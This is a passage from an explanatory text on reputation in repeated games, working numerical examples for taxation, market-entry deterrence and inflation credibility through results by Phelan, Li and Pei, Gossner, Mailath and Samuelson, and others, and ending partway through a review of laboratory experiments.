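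The tax game would have the same problem without Phelan's assumption that people see the tax rate even when nobody produces. If the rate were hidden in that case, a government with a reputation of 0.02 would collect nothing at any δ. If one household did produce, nobody else would notice, so a strategic government could seize its output without consequence.

In the entry game, too, when the rival stays out, nobody learns how the incumbent would have responded to entry. But the incumbent doesn't need to show its response then, because it is already earning 2. The problem doesn't arise for a central bank, because people observe inflation in every period, whatever they expected.

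### Surviving long enough to be believed

A player also has to survive the doubtful periods. If an incumbent has an 80% chance of surviving each price war, its chance of surviving nine is 13%. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (Luo 2024) shows that when players' actions can permanently end the game, a reputation may be worth almost nothing even to a very patient player.

This can happen in the entry game. Suppose that when a rival enters, the incumbent has a 90% chance of going out of business, whether it fights or shares. The equilibrium with a confession still exists if the incumbent is patient. The first rival enters, the incumbent shares, and if it survives, nobody enters again. Without the risk of failure, the incumbent lost one period's income by confessing. Now it loses, in expectation, nine tenths of what it could have earned, and its average payoff stays near 0.2 however close δ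 is to 1.

Luo restores the Stackelberg payoff with a Markov restriction like Phelan's. Once an incumbent has confessed, its reputation stays at zero and every later rival enters, so confessing is no longer attractive. If the incumbent values the future enough, after allowing for the risk of failure, it would always fight, and nobody enters. The 1989 theorem needs no such restriction for patient players without this risk.

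### Types that switch

In Phelan's model a committed government turns strategic with probability 0.05 each period, so some of the reputation it earns leaks away. The chance that it is committed at the start and stays committed for n periods is 0.02 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹, and the count has to use this shrinking number in place of μ₀. A government that always set the normal rate might face four doubtful periods at first and then about one more in every 18. (In Phelan's own equilibrium it faces three and then no more.)

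Switching also has an advantage for the government. With fixed types, a confiscation permanently reduces its reputation to zero, and the theorem then guarantees it nothing. Wolitzky describes a general result by Ekmekci and colleagues for a player whose type is redrawn from the prior with small probability ρ each period. After any history that can occur in equilibrium, the player's expected payoff has roughly the same lower bound as if it were starting with a reputation of ρμ₀. If ρ is one in 1,000 and 2% of governments are committed, that reputation is one in 50,000. In the tax game, the bound then allows for 11 doubtful periods instead of four, a modest loss in return for being able to start again.

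### Savers who live on

The theorem assumes a sequence of opponents who each play once. That reasonably describes rival firms, but savers live for many periods and own durable assets. Celentani and Pesendorfer (1996), in *Reputation in Dynamic Games*, prove a version of the theorem for a government facing a continuum of long-lived households, each too small to affect publicly observed outcomes. If nothing carries over between periods, as in Phelan's model, the original bound applies.

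When capital is lasting, a household deciding whether to invest has to predict taxes for several periods, so the government must convince it about all of them. Celentani and Pesendorfer show that the limit on the number of doubtful periods grows in proportion to the number of periods households look ahead. If households as doubtful as those in the tax game needed to feel safe for five periods ahead, there could be up to 21 doubtful periods instead of four.

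In the capital taxation example, a household can give up half a unit of income to build capital that yields one unit in every later period. The government needs one unit of revenue per household each period. It can tax capital income, or it can tax labour, which costs the household c > 1 units for each unit raised. Without hidden types, nobody ever invests, however patient everyone is. The threat of losing households' trust doesn't deter the government, because once the capital exists, the government can take all of its income for ever without reducing the capital.

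With commitment types, a patient government gets close to its best possible payoff of 1 in every Nash equilibrium, instead of 1 − c, which is negative. The type it imitates follows a plan rather than repeating one action. It leaves capital income untaxed just long enough for the investment to pay, then takes all of it. If households have a δ of 0.9, one untaxed period is enough, since it is worth 0.9 to them and the investment costs 0.5. Households invest only if they believe the government will follow this plan, though the plan falls some way short of a promise to tax capital lightly.

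Building a reputation fails when people's early doubts do permanent harm. In another of Celentani and Pesendorfer's examples, a government wants to open its economy to foreign competition after its firms have invested enough to survive. It can prove that it means to liberalise only by liberalising, which drives every firm that doubted it out of business. There may therefore be no firms left by the time the government has established its reputation.

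These results assume that the government is far more patient than the households, but a government that shares its citizens' preferences would be only as patient as they are. Celentani and Pesendorfer show that the result still holds when the government and households are equally patient, if any household can undo the effects of a past choice within a fixed number of periods. Saving meets this condition because a household that invested too little can invest later.

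The bound can fail for a seller of a durable good. Suppose half of the customers value the good at 5 and half at 2. A seller committed to a price just under 5 would earn an average of nearly 2.5 per customer, including those who don't buy. But there is an equilibrium in which the seller charges just under 2 and earns just under 2 per customer, however patient everyone is. If the seller tried a high price, patient customers would wait in case it was a type that planned to cut the price later, and they would wait long enough to make the high price unprofitable.

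### A single patient opponent

Each household is one of many and can ignore how the government might react to it individually, but an opponent big enough to provoke a reaction has to consider it. Wolitzky explains why this undermines the theorem even if the long-run player is much more patient than its opponent. By repeatedly taking the Stackelberg action, a player can convince its opponent that it will keep doing so as long as the opponent doesn't change its behaviour, but it can't show what it would do if the opponent did. The opponent may suspect that a cooperative reply would be punished, and it won't find out if it never tries one.

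This difficulty does not arise in the entry game. Fighting holds a rival to 0, the lowest payoff it can be forced to accept, so the rival cannot be punished with anything worse for staying out. A sufficiently patient incumbent can therefore still count on nearly its Stackelberg payoff when it repeatedly faces the same, less patient rival.

A reputation guarantees less when the two players are equally patient, because the opponent may hold out for as long as the player is willing to keep proving its commitment. Wolitzky reports a 1997 result by Cripps and Thomas about a game in which two players each get 1 if both choose a particular action and 0 otherwise. Their interests coincide, and each might be committed to that action. Even so, if the chance of commitment is small and both players are patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which their average payoffs are close to 0.

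Some noise can help the more patient player. Celentani, Fudenberg and colleagues, in *Maintaining a Reputation Against a Long-Lived Opponent*, assume that this player sees only an imperfect signal of what its opponent did. Every reward and punishment in its strategy then happens occasionally by accident, so the opponent learns the whole strategy, including the parts it would otherwise not have seen. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 1, the more patient player can get almost 1.5, less a small amount for the noise, by alternating between cooperation and defection while the other always cooperates. With less noise, however, these accidents take longer to happen, so the player has to be more patient.

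## How often the promise is kept

A high payoff for the long-run player does not guarantee good conduct. Li and Pei study how often a patient strategic player takes its Stackelberg action, giving later periods less weight, as average payoffs do. They find a minimum frequency that depends only on the stage game. If the player is sufficiently patient, every frequency between this minimum and 1 occurs in some equilibrium, and no equilibrium has a frequency appreciably below the minimum. The range is the same for any prior probability of commitment strictly between 0 and 1, so it applies even if the short-run players start out 99% sure that the long-run player is committed.

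The top of the range is easy to reach, because a patient player never lapses if people would never trust the player again after a lapse.

### Two conditions

To find the minimum, imagine a planner who divides the future into at most two kinds of period. The planner chooses the share of each kind, how the long-run player behaves in it and how the short-run players respond. The aim is to use the Stackelberg action as rarely as possible, subject to two conditions:

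1. In each kind of period, the short-run players' response is a best reply to the long-run player's actual mix of actions.
2. The long-run player's average payoff is at least its Stackelberg payoff.

The first condition holds because short-run players can badly misjudge the long-run player's behaviour in only a limited number of periods, and those periods hardly matter to a patient player. The second condition holds because the long-run player could always get almost its Stackelberg payoff by imitating the commitment type.

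If either condition were dropped, the minimum frequency in the tax game would be zero. If households didn't have to respond sensibly, they could produce in a quarter of periods and lose everything each time, which would give the government its 0.25. If the government didn't have to receive that payoff, nobody would ever produce and it would always set the confiscatory rate. Li and Pei's main contribution is to prove that the two conditions are also sufficient, so that an equilibrium exists for every frequency the conditions allow.

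The second condition depends on people seeing the tax rate even when nobody produces, but in the crisis model of Acharya and colleagues people don't see the rate when nobody produces.

### Confiscation in six periods out of seven

In the tax game, with output worth 1, households produce only if the chance of the normal rate is at least c/(1 − τ), or 0.4. If the chance is exactly 0.4, the government collects 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.7 on average when they produce, which is 1 − c in general. Since its Stackelberg payoff is only 0.25, it needs them to produce in just τ/(1 − c) of periods, or 5 out of 14. The minimum frequency of the normal rate is therefore

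c/(1 − τ) × τ/(1 − c) = τc/((1 − τ)(1 − c)) = 1/7.

Households produce in five of 14 typical periods. The government taxes normally in two of those five and confiscates in three. In the other nine, it sets the confiscatory rate but collects nothing because nobody produces. Its total revenue is 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1 = 3.5, the same as it would have collected by taxing normally in all 14 periods.

The government seizes output in only three periods out of 14, so "six periods out of seven" makes it sound more predatory than it is. A patient government can't seize output noticeably more often in any equilibrium, because households won't produce if the risk of seizure is above 60%, and its average revenue can't rise much above 0.25.

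A simple pattern of behaviour produces these numbers. After each confiscation, nobody produces for three periods. Then everyone produces again, expecting a 60% risk of confiscation. Confiscating brings in an extra 0.75, and three periods without production cost 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, so the government is indifferent and willing to randomise. (At δ = 0.99 three periods are slightly too few, so a coin toss that everyone sees must add a fourth about 6% of the time.)

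After the first confiscation, households know that the government is strategic, but this does it no lasting harm. They go back to producing because they expect even a strategic government to tax normally 40% of the time, which is just enough to make producing worthwhile. Li and Pei's own construction is more elaborate but uses the same idea. The government reveals its type early, and after that, periods of distrust offset whatever it has gained above its Stackelberg payoff.

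A lower risk of confiscation in the periods when households produce gives the frequencies between 1/7 and 1.

| Risk of confiscation when households produce | Share of periods with production | Frequency of the normal rate | Government's average revenue | Households' average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 30% | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0 |

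The government earns the same in every row, so a guarantee of its Stackelberg payoff does not determine whether households get all of the benefit of commitment or none.

The minimum rises with both the normal tax rate τ and the cost of producing c. If c rises from 0.3 to 0.5, households tolerate less risk, and the minimum rises from 1/7 to 1/3. Lowering τ to 10% reduces the minimum to 1/21, because households tolerate more risk and the government needs less revenue to match what it would earn under commitment.

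### Entry, and what a subsidy does

In Li and Pei's simultaneous version of the entry game, fighting means setting low prices whether or not anyone enters. Let γ be the chance of a fight at which a rival is indifferent, and let c₀ be the share of an unchallenged incumbent's profit that low prices cost it. The minimum frequency of fighting is

(1 − c₀)γ/(1 − c₀γ).

In the running example γ is 1/2. Suppose that low prices reduce the incumbent's payoff from 2 to 1 when nobody enters, so c₀ is also 1/2 and the Stackelberg payoff is 1. The minimum is then 0.25/0.75, or 1/3.

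Rivals stay out of four of six markets. The incumbent sets low prices in two of these, earning 1 in each, and high prices in the other two, earning 2 in each. Rivals enter the last two markets and the incumbent shares them, for an average of 1. The incumbent never fights a rival that has entered in this equilibrium, so the cost of fighting doesn't appear in the formula.

The formula requires c₀ to be above zero, so it doesn't cover Kreps and Wilson's version, in which a successful threat costs nothing.

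Suppose a policymaker pays rivals to enter. A subsidy of s raises γ to γ + s, because a rival that receives it will accept a greater risk of a fight. To keep rivals out, the incumbent must therefore fight more often. In the example, a subsidy of 0.25 raises the minimum frequency of fighting from 0.33 to 0.60, and a subsidy of 0.4 raises it to 0.82. Once the subsidy exceeds 0.5, rivals gain from entering even if they are certain of a fight, so fighting deters nobody and the incumbent never fights.

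A small subsidy can also reduce entry. Without it, rivals can enter up to a third of markets, since the incumbent must still earn its Stackelberg payoff on average. With a subsidy of 0.25, the incumbent earns less from the markets that rivals stay out of, because it has to keep prices low in more of them. It therefore needs more such markets, so rivals can enter at most a fifth. Customers get low prices more often, but the subsidy can work against a policymaker who wants more firms to enter.

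These figures are limits on what can happen, so a subsidy may not change anything in a particular equilibrium. If the incumbent already sets low prices in every market and nobody enters, a small subsidy changes neither. Li and Pei consider a cautious policymaker who doesn't know which equilibrium people are in and judges each policy by its worst one. For a seller whose customers choose between a premium and a basic product, Li and Pei recommend subsidising the basic product or taxing the premium one. Customers then demand better service before buying the premium product, so the seller has to provide it more often.

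### Inflation leaves no room for lapses

Li and Pei list Barro's game among their applications but don't calculate a minimum for it. Their theorem assumes a finite number of actions, whereas Barro's public can expect any rate of inflation. The following calculation applies their two conditions directly to his cost function, gπ²/2 − h(π − πᵉ).

Once the public correctly predicts how the policymaker mixes between inflation rates, expected inflation equals average inflation. Surprises then average zero, and the average loss is g/2 times the average of π². The Stackelberg loss is zero, so a patient policymaker can match it only if inflation is almost always close to zero. If the policymaker chooses between zero and 10%, the minimum frequency of zero inflation is 1.

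At a given level of patience, the promise can still be broken occasionally. With a prior of 0.1, a policymaker who always delivers zero inflation has an average loss of at most 2.3(1 − δ), in units of h²/g. A strategic policymaker can also gain from surprising the public with 10% inflation, but only until the first lapse reveals their type, and the total gain is at most 1. Each period of 10% inflation causes a loss of 1/2, so the frequency of such periods can't exceed 2 × 3.3(1 − δ). That is 6.6% at δ = 0.99 and 0.66% at δ = 0.999.

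The difference comes from how the short-run players respond. A household or a rival makes a yes-or-no choice, so it tolerates a good deal of misconduct before it changes its behaviour. The long-run player can exploit this to earn more than its Stackelberg payoff while people trust it, and the excess makes up for periods when they don't. In monetary policy, expected inflation rises as soon as inflation becomes more likely, so the policymaker has no such excess to make up for those periods.

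If the public could expect only zero or 10%, whichever was more likely, the policymaker could inflate half the time and people would still expect zero. The minimum would then fall from 1 to 1/3. Barro's objection to two-valued expectations therefore matters a great deal for conclusions about the policymaker's conduct.

| | Taxation | Entry | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a lapse that people tolerate | 60% | 50% | None without a higher forecast |
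| Highest average payoff while they trust | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Stackelberg payoff | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of periods in which they must trust | 5/14 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Minimum frequency of the promised action | 1/7 | 1/3 | 1 |

### Why the original models have a single path

The three original models make much more definite predictions. With 1,000 markets and a prior of one in ten, Kreps and Wilson's strategic incumbent would be certain to fight in all but the last four. Barro's policymaker, with the same prior and a long term, is certain to deliver zero inflation until the last four dates. In the fixed-type version of Phelan's model, a patient government never confiscates. All three frequencies are at or near the top of Li and Pei's range.

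This result comes from a known last period in Kreps and Wilson and in Barro, and from Markov behaviour in Phelan. Kreps and Wilson also need their condition on beliefs. Both assumptions rule out people dealing again with a player they know to be strategic. A known last period does this through backward induction, and Markov behaviour does it when types are fixed, because reputation then stays at zero after a lapse.

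The pattern with three periods of distrust requires two conditions that these assumptions exclude: households remember how long ago the last confiscation was, and there is always a future in which they can produce again. A permanent government whose citizens remember its history seems to meet both conditions, so the wide range is hard to dismiss for taxation. Imitation until near the end is a more convincing prediction for a policymaker who has a fixed term and doesn't care what follows.

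When types switch, Markov behaviour still leads to a single path, but conduct along it is not always good. In the running example, Phelan's government confiscates in about 46% of periods.

### Sharper predictions about conduct

Li and Pei's frequencies are averages over everything that might happen in an equilibrium, so a single history can't refute them. Li and Pei suggest studying a chain store in many separate towns where customers know only the local record. A researcher could then average across towns and would need to know only γ and c₀ (or their equivalents in another game), not the full payoffs.

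Pei gets more testable predictions from the model in which every type of government is tempted to confiscate. Suppose confiscation is worth 0.5 to the least tempted type, 1 to the most tempted, and something in between to a third type. In the equilibria that are best for a patient government, the middle type taxes normally in 25% of periods and confiscates in 37.5%, and nobody invests in the remaining 37.5%. These frequencies hold for all of this type's optimal strategies, so one long history could in principle test them.

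The share of periods without investment also indicates the smallest gain that investors think the government might get from confiscation. If that gain were only 0.025, the share would fall from 37.5% to about 6%. But these predictions assume that people have settled on one of the government's best equilibria.

*Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei 2022) instead limits what customers know about the past. They see only how often a seller lapsed in its last K sales, not when, and they don't know how long the seller has been in business. If K is small enough, a patient seller keeps its promise almost all the time in every equilibrium.

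Suppose that customers tolerate a 10% chance of poor service and the seller lapses once in every K sales. With K = 20, a customer who sees one lapse estimates the chance of another in the current sale at about 5% and still trusts the seller, so the lapse goes unpunished. With K = 5, the chance is about 20%, and the customer no longer trusts the seller. The cutoff is K = 10, so a longer memory can make customers worse off.

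This result would rule out the low frequencies in the entry game if rivals had short enough memories and low prices cost the incumbent more when a rival entered than when it stayed out. With γ = 1/2, however, the result would apply only if rivals remembered no more than the last market. It doesn't cover the tax game, because it requires that the player lose less by keeping the promise when people trust the player. Taxing at the normal rate costs the government 0.75 for each household that produces and nothing if none do.

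A firm can also have an incentive to supply high quality yet gain little from its reputation. In *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei 2023), an opportunistic firm can cheaply erase the record of a sale, while an honest one always supplies high quality and erases nothing. In every equilibrium, the opportunist has some incentive to supply high quality and build up a good record. But if firms stay in business long enough, its average payoff is close to the zero it would earn with no reputation, even if nearly all firms are honest.

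Customers in this model see only the records that remain. They expect a long-lived honest firm to have a long record, so they distrust a firm with a short one, and trust grows slowly. But an opportunist that can erase its lapses will supply high quality only if each good record improves its prospects quickly. When firms live long enough, trust can grow slowly and prospects still improve quickly only if some opportunists reveal themselves by leaving a bad record in place, which makes customers think better of the rest. An opportunist that reveals itself earns almost nothing, and since opportunists are willing to do this, their other options can't be worth more.

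## What the public can observe, and reputations that fade

In the three original models, everyone sees every past action, whether a fight, a tax rate or a period's inflation. In practice, people often get only a rough indication of what the long-run player did. For instance, price setters see actual inflation but not the inflation rate the central bank was aiming for.

### Counting doubts when reports are unreliable

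Suppose savers in the tax game each live for one period and learn about past tax rates only from a public report, which is right two times out of three. The government's type is fixed and its starting reputation is 0.02. A report of confiscation no longer proves that the government is strategic, and the government's reputation can fall even if it always sets the normal rate. The earlier count of doubtful periods relied on reputation never falling while the government set the normal rate.

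Fudenberg and Levine proved in 1992 that the payoff bound survives noise of this kind, as long as the signals still distinguish the promised action from the alternatives. Gossner derived such bounds more simply in *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation* (2011), using relative entropy, which measures how far a forecast is from the truth. If outcomes have true probabilities p and forecast probabilities q, relative entropy is the average of ln(p/q), weighted by p. It is zero when the forecast is correct and positive otherwise.

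Suppose the government always sets the normal rate.

1. Savers' forecast of the whole series of reports gives a weight of 0.02 to the forecast that is right for a committed government. They therefore assign any series at least 0.02 times its true probability, and the logarithm of the true probability over theirs is never above ln(1/0.02), or 3.91.
2. That logarithm is a sum with one term for each period, and the average of each term is the relative entropy of that period's forecast. The errors in all periods together therefore average at most 3.91, however long the game lasts.
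3. In a doubtful period, savers think the chance of the normal rate is at most 0.4. They then expect a favourable report with probability at most 0.4 × 2/3 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.47, when the true probability is 0.67. The relative entropy of such a forecast is at least 0.081.
4. There can be at most 3.91/0.081, or about 48, doubtful periods on average.

If the report is always right, each doubtful forecast uses up at least 0.92 of the 3.91, so there can be at most four doubtful periods, as found before. If the report were right only half the time, it would carry no information, so a doubtful forecast would use up none of the 3.91 and there would be no bound on the number of doubtful periods.

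| Reports are right | Doubtful periods on average, at most | Guaranteed average revenue, δ = 0.99 | Guaranteed average revenue, δ = 0.999 | Highest average revenue without hidden types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 4 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% of the time | 7.7 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Two thirds of the time | 48 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0 |

The last column shows the case where everyone knows that the government is strategic. Reports are right two thirds of the time, so confiscating raises the chance of a bad report only from one third to two thirds. To offset the 0.75 gain from confiscating, each bad report would have to reduce the government's later revenue by 2.25. But a government that never confiscates still gets a bad report a third of the time, so it would lose an average of 0.75 per period, more than the 0.25 it collects. The threat of losing trust therefore can't deter confiscation,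 and nobody ever produces.

Noise therefore weakens the bound but can increase the gain from having a reputation. Mailath and Samuelson show this with a firm and its customers. If signals of the firm's effort are right two thirds of the time and customers know its type, the firm never works hard, however patient it is. If customers instead see a small chance that the firm is committed to high effort, a patient firm is guaranteed almost its Stackelberg payoff.

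### A central bank that benefits from ambiguity

Cukierman and Meltzer (1986), in *A Theory of Ambiguity, Credibility, and Inflation under Discretion and Asymmetric Information*, studied a central bank that controls the money supply imperfectly. Their model has no commitment type. The value the bank places on surprise inflation, h in the inflation game, changes gradually, and only the bank knows the current h. People try to infer h from past money growth, which is the growth the bank planned plus a random control error.

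Cukierman and Meltzer measure a central bank's credibility by how quickly people notice that its aims have changed. Suppose the control error accounts for half of the variance in people's forecasting mistakes. If money then grows two points faster than they expected, they attribute one point to a change in the bank's plans and one to control error. If the bank controls money less precisely, they attribute more of the surprise to control error and take longer to notice a change in its aims.

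When control is imprecise, expectations respond less to inflation, so the bank has less to lose from inflating and average inflation is higher. But the bank also gains more influence over when surprises happen. It most wants a surprise when h is high, and it can create a large one then because expectations haven't yet adjusted. Cukierman and Meltzer show that the bank may therefore choose less precise control than it could have.

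### Why people learn the truth in the end

In the tax example with the least reliable reports, no threat works, so the government's guarantee of 0.24 depends entirely on doubt about its type. That doubt doesn't last. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved in 2004 that if a player's type is fixed and noisy signals keep arriving, people eventually become almost certain that a strategic player is strategic.

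Mailath and Samuelson present a later proof by Gossner. Suppose a strategic government kept some of its reputation for ever. If savers expected the two types of government to behave differently, they could tell them apart, so they must have come to expect normal taxation from both. They then produce regardless of the latest report. Eventually the government realises that savers will keep producing for many periods, even after bad reports. It therefore confiscates, because it would lose nothing until far in the future. But savers who know this can't expect normal taxation from both types.

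A government with a reputation of 0.99 is tempted to confiscate because one bad report does its reputation little harm. If savers think that a strategic government would confiscate, the report halves the odds that the government is committed, from 99:1 to about 50:1. Its reputation falls to 0.98, and everyone still produces. If the public could observe the government's actions perfectly, a single confiscation would reduce its reputation to zero.

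The theorem also requires that the player would gain by breaking its promise when people trust it. This is true of the government and the central bank, but not of Kreps and Wilson's incumbent, which gains nothing by breaking its promise while rivals stay out. Rivals also receive no new evidence in those periods, so the incumbent's reputation can last.

The payoff bound is consistent with the fading of reputations. The bound applies to the average payoff from the start of the game, for a player who is patient enough given its starting reputation, whereas the theorem on fading holds patience fixed and concerns the distant future. At δ = 0.99, everything after period 500 makes up less than 1% of the average payoff, so a collapse of trust then hardly affects it. In Mailath and Samuelson's example, a patient firm can earn more than 1.75 on average, compared with 1 if customers knew its type, even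 though it is almost certain to end up providing low effort for ever.

The firm may not care about such a late collapse, but customers who arrive after it do. Mailath and Samuelson add that an economist often doesn't know when a relationship began. A central bank that has operated for a century may already be in the part of the game that the payoff bound barely constrains.

### Replacement keeps doubt alive

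If types can change, what the public learns about a long-run player may be out of date. Kartik and colleagues note that the public may then never learn the type of any particular long-run player. The payoff guarantee that Ekmekci and colleagues proved in 2012 for players who are rarely replaced also holds when signals are noisy.

In the earlier example, with a one in 1,000 chance of replacement in each period, the government's reputation never falls below one in 50,000, however bad the reports have been. If reports are right two thirds of the time and δ = 0.999, a strategic government can then expect an average payoff of at least about 0.21. With fixed types, the corresponding figure is 0.24 at the start of the game, but the government's expected payoff eventually falls to zero.

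The guarantee requires patience to increase fast enough as replacements become rarer. This is not very demanding, because the number of possible doubtful periods depends on the replacement rate only through its logarithm. In the example, making replacements a thousand times rarer would add about 85 such periods.

Replacement by bad types can help too. In a 2001 model by Mailath and Samuelson, a competent firm works hard to distinguish itself from an inept one, which never works hard. If types are fixed, customers can grow so sure the firm is competent that one bad outcome barely changes their opinion, and the firm stops making an effort. If an inept firm might have taken over unnoticed, customers never become that sure, so a competent firm always has a reason to work hard. This result, like Phelan's, assumes that behaviour depends only on current reputation.

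### News about the incumbent's type

People can also learn about a player's type from sources that don't depend on its actions. Dilmé and Kolb add such news to the chain-store game with a known last market. After each market, everyone sees a reading that tends to be higher if the incumbent is the type that always fights. In their example, readings are normally distributed with a mean of 1 for this strong type and 0 for a strategic incumbent, and a standard deviation of 1.5 for both. Someone who thought the two types equally likely could guess the right one from a single reading 63% of the time.

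The solution again works backward from the last market and gives a cutoff for each rival, who enters if the incumbent's reputation is below it. The cutoff is b times the reputation at which a strategic incumbent's expected later income just covers the cost of a fight. With the payoffs of the running example and almost no discounting, the last three cutoffs, counting back from the end, are 0.5, 0.28 and 0.15, compared with 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 without news. News tends to lower a strategic incumbent's reputation, so the incumbent needs a higher reputation after a fight to make up for the expected loss.

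With or without news, the cutoffs rise as the last market approaches. An incumbent with fewer markets left to protect will fight only if fighting brings it a higher reputation. A fight can raise its reputation that much only if strategic incumbents fight less often, which encourages rivals to enter.

Without news, the cutoffs shrink towards zero as more markets are added at the start of the game, so even the smallest doubt eventually deters entry. With news, whether an incumbent with a tiny reputation can deter entry at the start of a very long game depends on how much a fight costs.

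1. When a rival is just indifferent about entering, the chance of a fight is one half, so a fight doubles the incumbent's reputation. That puts it at about twice the next rival's cutoff. In logarithms, the margin is ln 2, or 0.69.
2. News then reduces the logarithm of a strategic incumbent's odds of being strong by an average of 0.22 per market. This figure is the relative entropy between the two types' readings, the same measure that Gossner uses.
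3. Once its reputation is back below the cutoff, the next rival enters, and the incumbent expects to earn nothing more.

If the odds fell smoothly, the margin would last 3.1 markets. Because readings vary, reputation usually lands somewhat below the cutoff when it first crosses it, which raises the average time, but to no more than 5.9 markets. Only the markets before the crossing bring in income, so a fight yields between 2.1 and 4.9 of them on average. In Dilmé and Kolb's example, each is worth 1 and a fight costs 5. The fight therefore earns less than it costs, so a small enough reputation does not deter rivals, however long the game lasts. Without news, deterrence would have survived any cost below 19 at their δ of 0.95.

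More patience makes distant markets more valuable, but a fight today doesn't protect them, because news will have worn away its effect by then. As δ approaches 1, the highest cost at which full deterrence is possible therefore approaches a finite limit, the value of one market without entry times the average number of such markets gained from a fight.

When the cost is above the limit, the early cutoffs settle at a level above zero. An incumbent whose reputation starts below that level faces entry from the first market, while one that starts above it keeps rivals out until bad news accumulates. In a long enough game, a strategic incumbent faces entry in nearly every market.

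Deterrence is more robust in the running example, where a market is worth 2 and a fight costs only 1. Dilmé and Kolb's conditions imply that a sufficiently patient incumbent still achieves full deterrence if a single reading would identify its type at most 68% of the time. Deterrence fails if a reading would do so at least 87% of the time.

Wiseman in 2009 and Hu in 2014 studied news in endless games with simultaneous moves and found lower bounds on the incumbent's payoff. With the running example's payoffs and a standard deviation of 1.5, Hu's bound guarantees a very patient incumbent about 1.04 per market. The same incumbent earns almost 2 in Dilmé and Kolb's game if the game is long enough, but their result depends on there being a known last market. An endless game with sequential moves always has an equilibrium with full deterrence, provided the incumbent is patient enough to fight at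 all.

Better information can strengthen deterrence. An impatient incumbent cares mainly about the next market, and a signal that separates mildly bad news from very bad news can improve its chance of keeping the next rival out. But if the signal becomes precise enough, the incumbent and its rivals behave almost as they would if there were only one market.

When news does break down deterrence, rivals gain and a strategic incumbent loses. The firms' combined payoff falls if a market without entry is worth more to the incumbent than unopposed entry is to a rival. This holds in the running example, where the two payoffs are 2 and 1/2. Customers benefit if competition and price wars lower prices.

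### Short records

With noise or news, people gather more evidence over time. If old evidence disappears, they may never learn a player's type, even if that type never changes. In Liu's *Information Acquisition and Reputation Dynamics* (2011), customers have to pay to look into a firm's past. An opportunistic firm behaves well until its last lapse is further back than any customer will look. It then exploits its customers, and the cycle repeats.

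Mailath and Samuelson solve a simple case in which each short-run player sees only the previous period's action. Applied to the tax game with one-period savers, δ = 0.9 and a starting reputation of at least 0.4, it gives the following pattern:

- After a period with the normal rate, everyone produces and a strategic government confiscates.
- After a confiscation, 55% of savers produce, and the government sets the normal rate with probability 0.4.

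Savers who see a confiscation know that the government is strategic, but a 60% risk of another leaves them indifferent about whether to save. Those who see the normal rate can't tell a committed government from a strategic one that has just chosen that rate to clear its record. The strategic government confiscates in five periods out of seven. If it starts with a clean record, it raises average revenue of 0.59, more than twice its Stackelberg payoff, because savers never see more than one of its confiscations.

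Liu and Skrzypacz (2014) let customers see only the last K periods. As Mailath and Samuelson describe the model, a strategic firm with K good periods behind it immediately provides the lowest quality. It then randomises between good and bad quality until it has again had K good periods in a row. If K is large enough, a very patient firm earns about its Stackelberg payoff after any history, not only at the start. While the firm rebuilds its record, customers can see that it is opportunistic, but they trust it more as the lapse gets older because it has more reason to provide good quality when it will soon have a clean record to exploit.

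Phelan's government also builds up trust and then betrays it, but trust recovers for a different reason. His households remember the last confiscation, and they become more confident because a committed government may have taken over since. In Liu and Skrzypacz's model of short records, the firm's type never changes, and trust returns fully only when customers can no longer see the betrayal. The firm exploits that trust as soon as its record is clean, so a customer who knew it was strategic could predict the date. Phelan's government may confiscate at any point in the recovery, and a long clean record makes confiscation less likely.

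A third party can sustain a reputation by limiting what people see. Mailath and Samuelson summarise a scheme of this kind that Ekmekci described in 2011. A ratings agency receives noisy signals of a firm's effort but publishes only a rating, and each customer sees only the latest one. Customers withhold their trust for a while after a low rating, so the firm works hard to avoid one. Customers never collect enough evidence to learn the firm's type, so a patient firm can earn close to its Stackelberg payoff after any history.

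This works because the firm doesn't control the record. In Pei's model of erasable records, customers distrust a short record. Pei shows that even if honest firms agreed to show only part of their history, so that short records looked less suspicious, a long-lived opportunist would earn no more than if customers saw no records at all. If customers need a 40% chance of high quality before they trust a firm, and fewer than 40% of firms are honest, an opportunist that expects to stay in business long enough earns almost nothing, however much of their history honest firms agree to show.

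## Laboratory tests of the three models

Outside the laboratory, people never learn a government's or a central bank's type for certain. In an experiment, researchers can assign types at random, set the payoffs and control what each participant sees. Laboratory games are short, so they suit tests of the definite paths in Kreps and Wilson's model better than tests of the long-run frequencies in Li and Pei's. The experiments test whether strategic players imitate early and betray late, whether mixing rates change with payoffs as predicted, and whether opponents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. The evidence is much stronger for early imitation than for the predicted mixing rates.

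### Monopolists with eight markets

Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, had a monopolist face a different entrant in each of eight periods. As in Kreps and Wilson's model, a monopolist could be strong or weak. Weak monopolists often fought all the early entrants, as the model predicts. They also did so in sessions where the researchers had created no strong monopolists, where Selten's argument implies that nobody should fight. *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing* rejects several of Kreps and Wilson's more detailed predictions and finds important deviations from more general sequential equilibrium models.

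In *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, Tingley and Walter (2011) used the same payoffs with Princeton students, but some incumbents faced four entrants and others eight. One incumbent in three was strong, and everyone knew this proportion. Participants played the whole game four times and earned between $18 and $30. Brandts and Figueras (2003) had earlier varied the number of entrants in a somewhat similar way in *An exploration of reputation formation in experimental games*.

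A weak incumbent got 300 points if the entrant stayed out, 160 if it shared the market and 70 if it fought. Fighting instead of sharing therefore lost the incumbent 90 points, while keeping out the next entrant gained it 140. For the incumbent to be indifferent between fighting and sharing, the next entrant must stay out 64% of the time after a fight. With eight entrants, weak incumbents should fight the first three for certain and then start to randomize between fighting and sharing. With four, they should randomize from the start.

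Most weak incumbents gave way to the first entrant in both versions. Weak incumbents with eight markets to protect fought the first entrant 24 percentage points less often than those with four, although they had more to gain from a reputation. Incumbents fought more in the middle of the game. Those that had not yet given way usually kept fighting until the second-to-last market, then shared the last one.

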